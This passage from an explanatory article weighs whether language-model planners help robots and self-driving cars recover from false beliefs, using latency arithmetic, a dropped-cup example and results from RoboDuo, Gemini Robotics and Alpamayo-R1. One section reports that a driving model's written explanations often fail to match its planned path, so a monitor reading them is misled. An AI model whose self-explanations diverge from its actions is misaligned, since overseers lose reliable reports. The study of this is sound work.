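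The planner also has no reliable measure of its own uncertainty. In one test by Heckman and colleagues, a vision-language model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 16 percentage points on average. Calibrating it against a separate source of perception reduced the gap to one point but didn't remove individual errors. In one 60-second stretch of a recorded drive, the team's program rejected 1,255 of the model's claims because they conflicted with the other source at that moment.

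A language model can also explain a conflict away, because it can produce a convincing account of almost any situation. NVIDIA researchers found that training a driving model to give better explanations did not by itself make them match its driving. They graded the explanations from 0 to 5 and used a simple rule to check whether each agreed with the planned path.

| Training | Explanation grade | Explanations that matched the path | Average path error |
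|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m |
| Plus a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m |
| Plus a reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m |
| Plus a reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m |

Even in the last version, about one explanation in six did not match the path under that rule. A program that monitored the car by reading its explanations would sometimes classify the car as slowing down when it was not.

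A planner with a lasting memory can preserve an error after the evidence for it has gone. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent may store one successful run as a skill and later use it where it doesn't fit. Similarly, a recovery system that stores its solutions may save a useless repair and try it again if its checker wrongly reports that the repair worked.

### Why a slow planner cannot be the only safeguard

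At 13 m/s (29 mph), a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in

13² / (2 × 7) ≈ 12 m

If its planner makes a decision every 2 seconds, the car covers 26 m between decisions, more than twice its braking distance.

If an obstacle appears 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 13 m/s with a braking distance of 12 m, the car must start braking within (30 − 12) / 13 ≈ 1.4 seconds to stop in time. A planner that runs every 2 seconds and produces each plan instantly would miss that deadline about three times in ten. If it also needs 2 seconds to compute each plan, it will always miss the deadline.

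The table gives the worst case, in which the obstacle appears just after the planner has received its images. The planner must finish its current decision before it can start one that takes the obstacle into account.

| Time to make each decision | Longest wait | Distance covered while waiting | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 2.6 m | 15 m |
| 2 s | 4 s | 52 m | 64 m |
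| 4 s | 8 s | 104 m | 116 m |

The first and last rows correspond to measured speeds for NVIDIA's driving model. *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics card when the model writes an explanation, and 29 milliseconds when it doesn't. Jeon and colleagues measured about 4 seconds for the released model on a small desktop AI computer, a delay they call impractical for real-time driving. They add that such slow models often run alongside a lightweight, faster driving model, in which case a long delay is acceptable.

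That arrangement works only if the faster layer can brake on its own and an old answer cannot override a newer sensor reading. At 13 m/s, a vehicle travels 52 m in the 4 seconds a planner takes to report "path clear". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a similar problem with judging whether a robot has succeeded. When the researchers simulated the delay, the judgements were often out of date by the time they arrived.

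A slow planner is more useful when a false belief develops well before it can do harm. For about four seconds in Tempe, Uber's software predicted that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path. A planner that produced an answer every 2 seconds might have had one or two chances to correct that prediction and slow the car. Cruise's robotaxi stood still for only 0.05 seconds before it moved again, so a planner could have helped only if the car had stayed stopped until the planner produced an answer.

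### An empty gripper that the software reports as full

Suppose a household robot has to put a cup in a cupboard. Its gripper closes on the cup, and the software sets the flag "holding cup: yes". The cup then slips out and lands on a rug. The gripper's sensor now measures a gap of 0 mm between the fingers instead of the cup's 70 mm, but the code never clears the flag.

The error passes up to the planner, which receives the flag but not the gap. The planner therefore instructs the policy to put the cup in the cupboard, which passes the error back down. The policy moves the arm to the cupboard, opens the empty gripper and signals that it has finished. The planner then records "cup in cupboard" in its memory.

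The next day, someone asks for the cup, and the robot doesn't find it in the cupboard. The planner may infer that somebody took it, which fits everything in its memory but sends the robot to look in the wrong places.

Part of this example resembles how real policies behave. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RoboDuo* that a policy trained on few examples of dropped objects may continue its learned movement after a drop and "place" the object with an empty gripper.

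Each design could catch the error at a different point:

| Design | Where it would catch the error | How it could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller that monitors the finger gap | In the controller, within a fraction of a second | It checks the gap only once, when the gripper closes |
| Learned policy alone | In the policy, if the image of an empty gripper makes it grasp again | Its training included too few dropped objects |
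| Planner that receives only status reports | In the planner, when a later report lists an empty cupboard | Belief inertia, or another explanation for the missing cup |
| Planner that receives images | In the planner, when it judges whether the step is finished | The cupboard door hides the shelf, or the judgement is out of date |
| Planner with a separate gripper monitor | In the monitor, as soon as the cup drops | The monitor fails and the planner trusts it |

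A direct measurement can be stronger evidence than a planner's judgement of an image. Suppose the flag is right 95% of the time, so the odds that the gripper holds the cup start at 19:1. A visual checker recognises 60% of failures and wrongly reports a failure in 6% of successes. If it reports a failure, the odds fall by a factor of ten, to 1.9:1, and "holding" is still more likely than "empty". An "empty" reading from a gap sensor that is right 99% of the time would divide the original odds by 99, making "empty" about five times as likely as "holding".

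The controller is therefore best placed to detect the drop, if it keeps checking the gap. The planner is more useful afterwards, when the robot has to work out where the cup went. To help with that, the planner needs a report that the grasp failed, not just a corrected flag.

### Comparisons on robots

The RoboDuo experiments come closest to a direct test of recovery. Wang and colleagues ran the same trained policies with and without a coding agent, a language model that writes a short program to control the robot's attempt. The program lets one policy try the whole task once, then uses a vision-language model to check the result. If the task is incomplete, a second policy, trained on short steps such as grasping or placing, tries each remaining step up to three times.

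X-VLA and π0.5 are the two vision-language-action models in the tests. The altered tasks change where objects are or what the robot has to do. The last column is calculated from the success rates.

| Test | Success without the agent | Success with the agent | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, long tasks, X-VLA | 87.4% | 91.6% | 33% |
| Simulation, long tasks, π0.5 | 93.6% | 96.2% | 41% |
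| Simulation, altered tasks, X-VLA | 5.0% | 5.7% | 1% |
| Simulation, altered tasks, π0.5 | 32.1% | 39.3% | 11% |
| Physical robot, arranging fruit, X-VLA | 11 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 26% |

The agent helped most where the policies were already competent. When X-VLA could hardly do the altered tasks, detecting its failures made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues also note that the accuracy of the completion check limits the gains.

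On the physical robot, five more successes in 30 trials could easily be chance. A real benefit is more likely because the average number of fruits in the basket rose in all three layouts, from about 2.0 to 2.8 out of four overall. This version also had a gripper monitor. The program switched to the second policy if an object dropped, if the robot held something for too long, or if placing a fruit did not increase the number in the basket. If the monitor missed a drop, the fruit count would still reveal the empty gripper.

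These results don't show how much of the gain came from the language model. RoboDuo also added a second policy and extra attempts, and the experiments didn't test the same policies and retries under a simple fixed program. But the choice of language model did matter. With π0.5 on the altered tasks, replacing a small specialised model with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 39.3% to 41.5%, or from 45.7% to 49.8% when the policy had received broader training. The GPT-6 Astra runs used a tenth as many trials, so the exact differences are uncertain. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the programs the models wrote, but each model also judged whether the task was complete, so better checking may explain part of it.

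In RoboDuo's simulated tests, success was never lower than with the policy alone when the small specialised model was the agent. With GPT-6 Astra as the agent, it was lower in two comparisons on the altered tasks, but by no more than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The design limits the harm a planner can do, because the planner cannot interrupt the policy's first attempt and intervenes only if the check reports a failure. A planner that controls every step has more opportunities to introduce errors.

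*Gemini Robotics 1.5* tested such a planner on eight long tasks with physical robots. The action model alone made at most 44% progress on any task, while the full system often reached nearly 80%. However, several tasks required searching the web or remembering an earlier arrangement of objects, so the difference mainly measures planning ability rather than recovery from false beliefs.

The paper's failure analysis compares the specialised planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, in the same role, and shows what errors a planner can add.

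| Cause of failure | General planner | Specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

More than half of the failures came from the planning layer even with the better planner. Ending a step too early leaves the planner with a false belief like the one about the cup. The newer model still has difficulty judging progress. Hansen and Xu report that it correctly identified which fifth of a task a robot had reached in 57.4% of cases, compared with about 20% for guessing.

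Recova's eight additional successes on physical robots also point towards a benefit, but again the language-model monitor and the new repair skill arrived together.

### Comparisons in driving

The evidence for driving is weaker. *Alpamayo-R1* compared its model with a version that generated paths without written reasoning, in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the drivable area in 11% of scenes with reasoning and 17% without. It came too close to another road user in 3% of scenes with reasoning and 4% without. Each figure is uncertain by two or three percentage points, so the first difference suggests that reasoning helped, but the second could easily be chance.

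The simulated traffic repeated recorded movements and did not react to the car. The researchers also excluded any event in which the car was more than 4 m from the original recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there. Some of the largest errors may therefore be missing from the results. NVIDIA drove a test car through city streets without human intervention, but did not run a comparison drive with the version that lacks reasoning.

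Both versions in the simulation were built on a language model, so the experiment tested the effect of writing out an explanation. It did not test the effect of adding a language model to a conventional driving system. The RoboDuo policies also contain language models, so those results concern the effect of adding an extra planning layer and do not compare language models with conventional control.

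No published study appears to have measured how often a robot or car recovers from a deliberately introduced false position, track or sensor diagnosis with and without a language-model planner. There also seems to be no comparison of such a planner with a conventional controller that has well-designed monitoring, such as continuous checks of a gripper's finger gap. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots with a slow reasoning layer, treats reasoning models as candidates for that layer, with their value in complete systems still to be shown.
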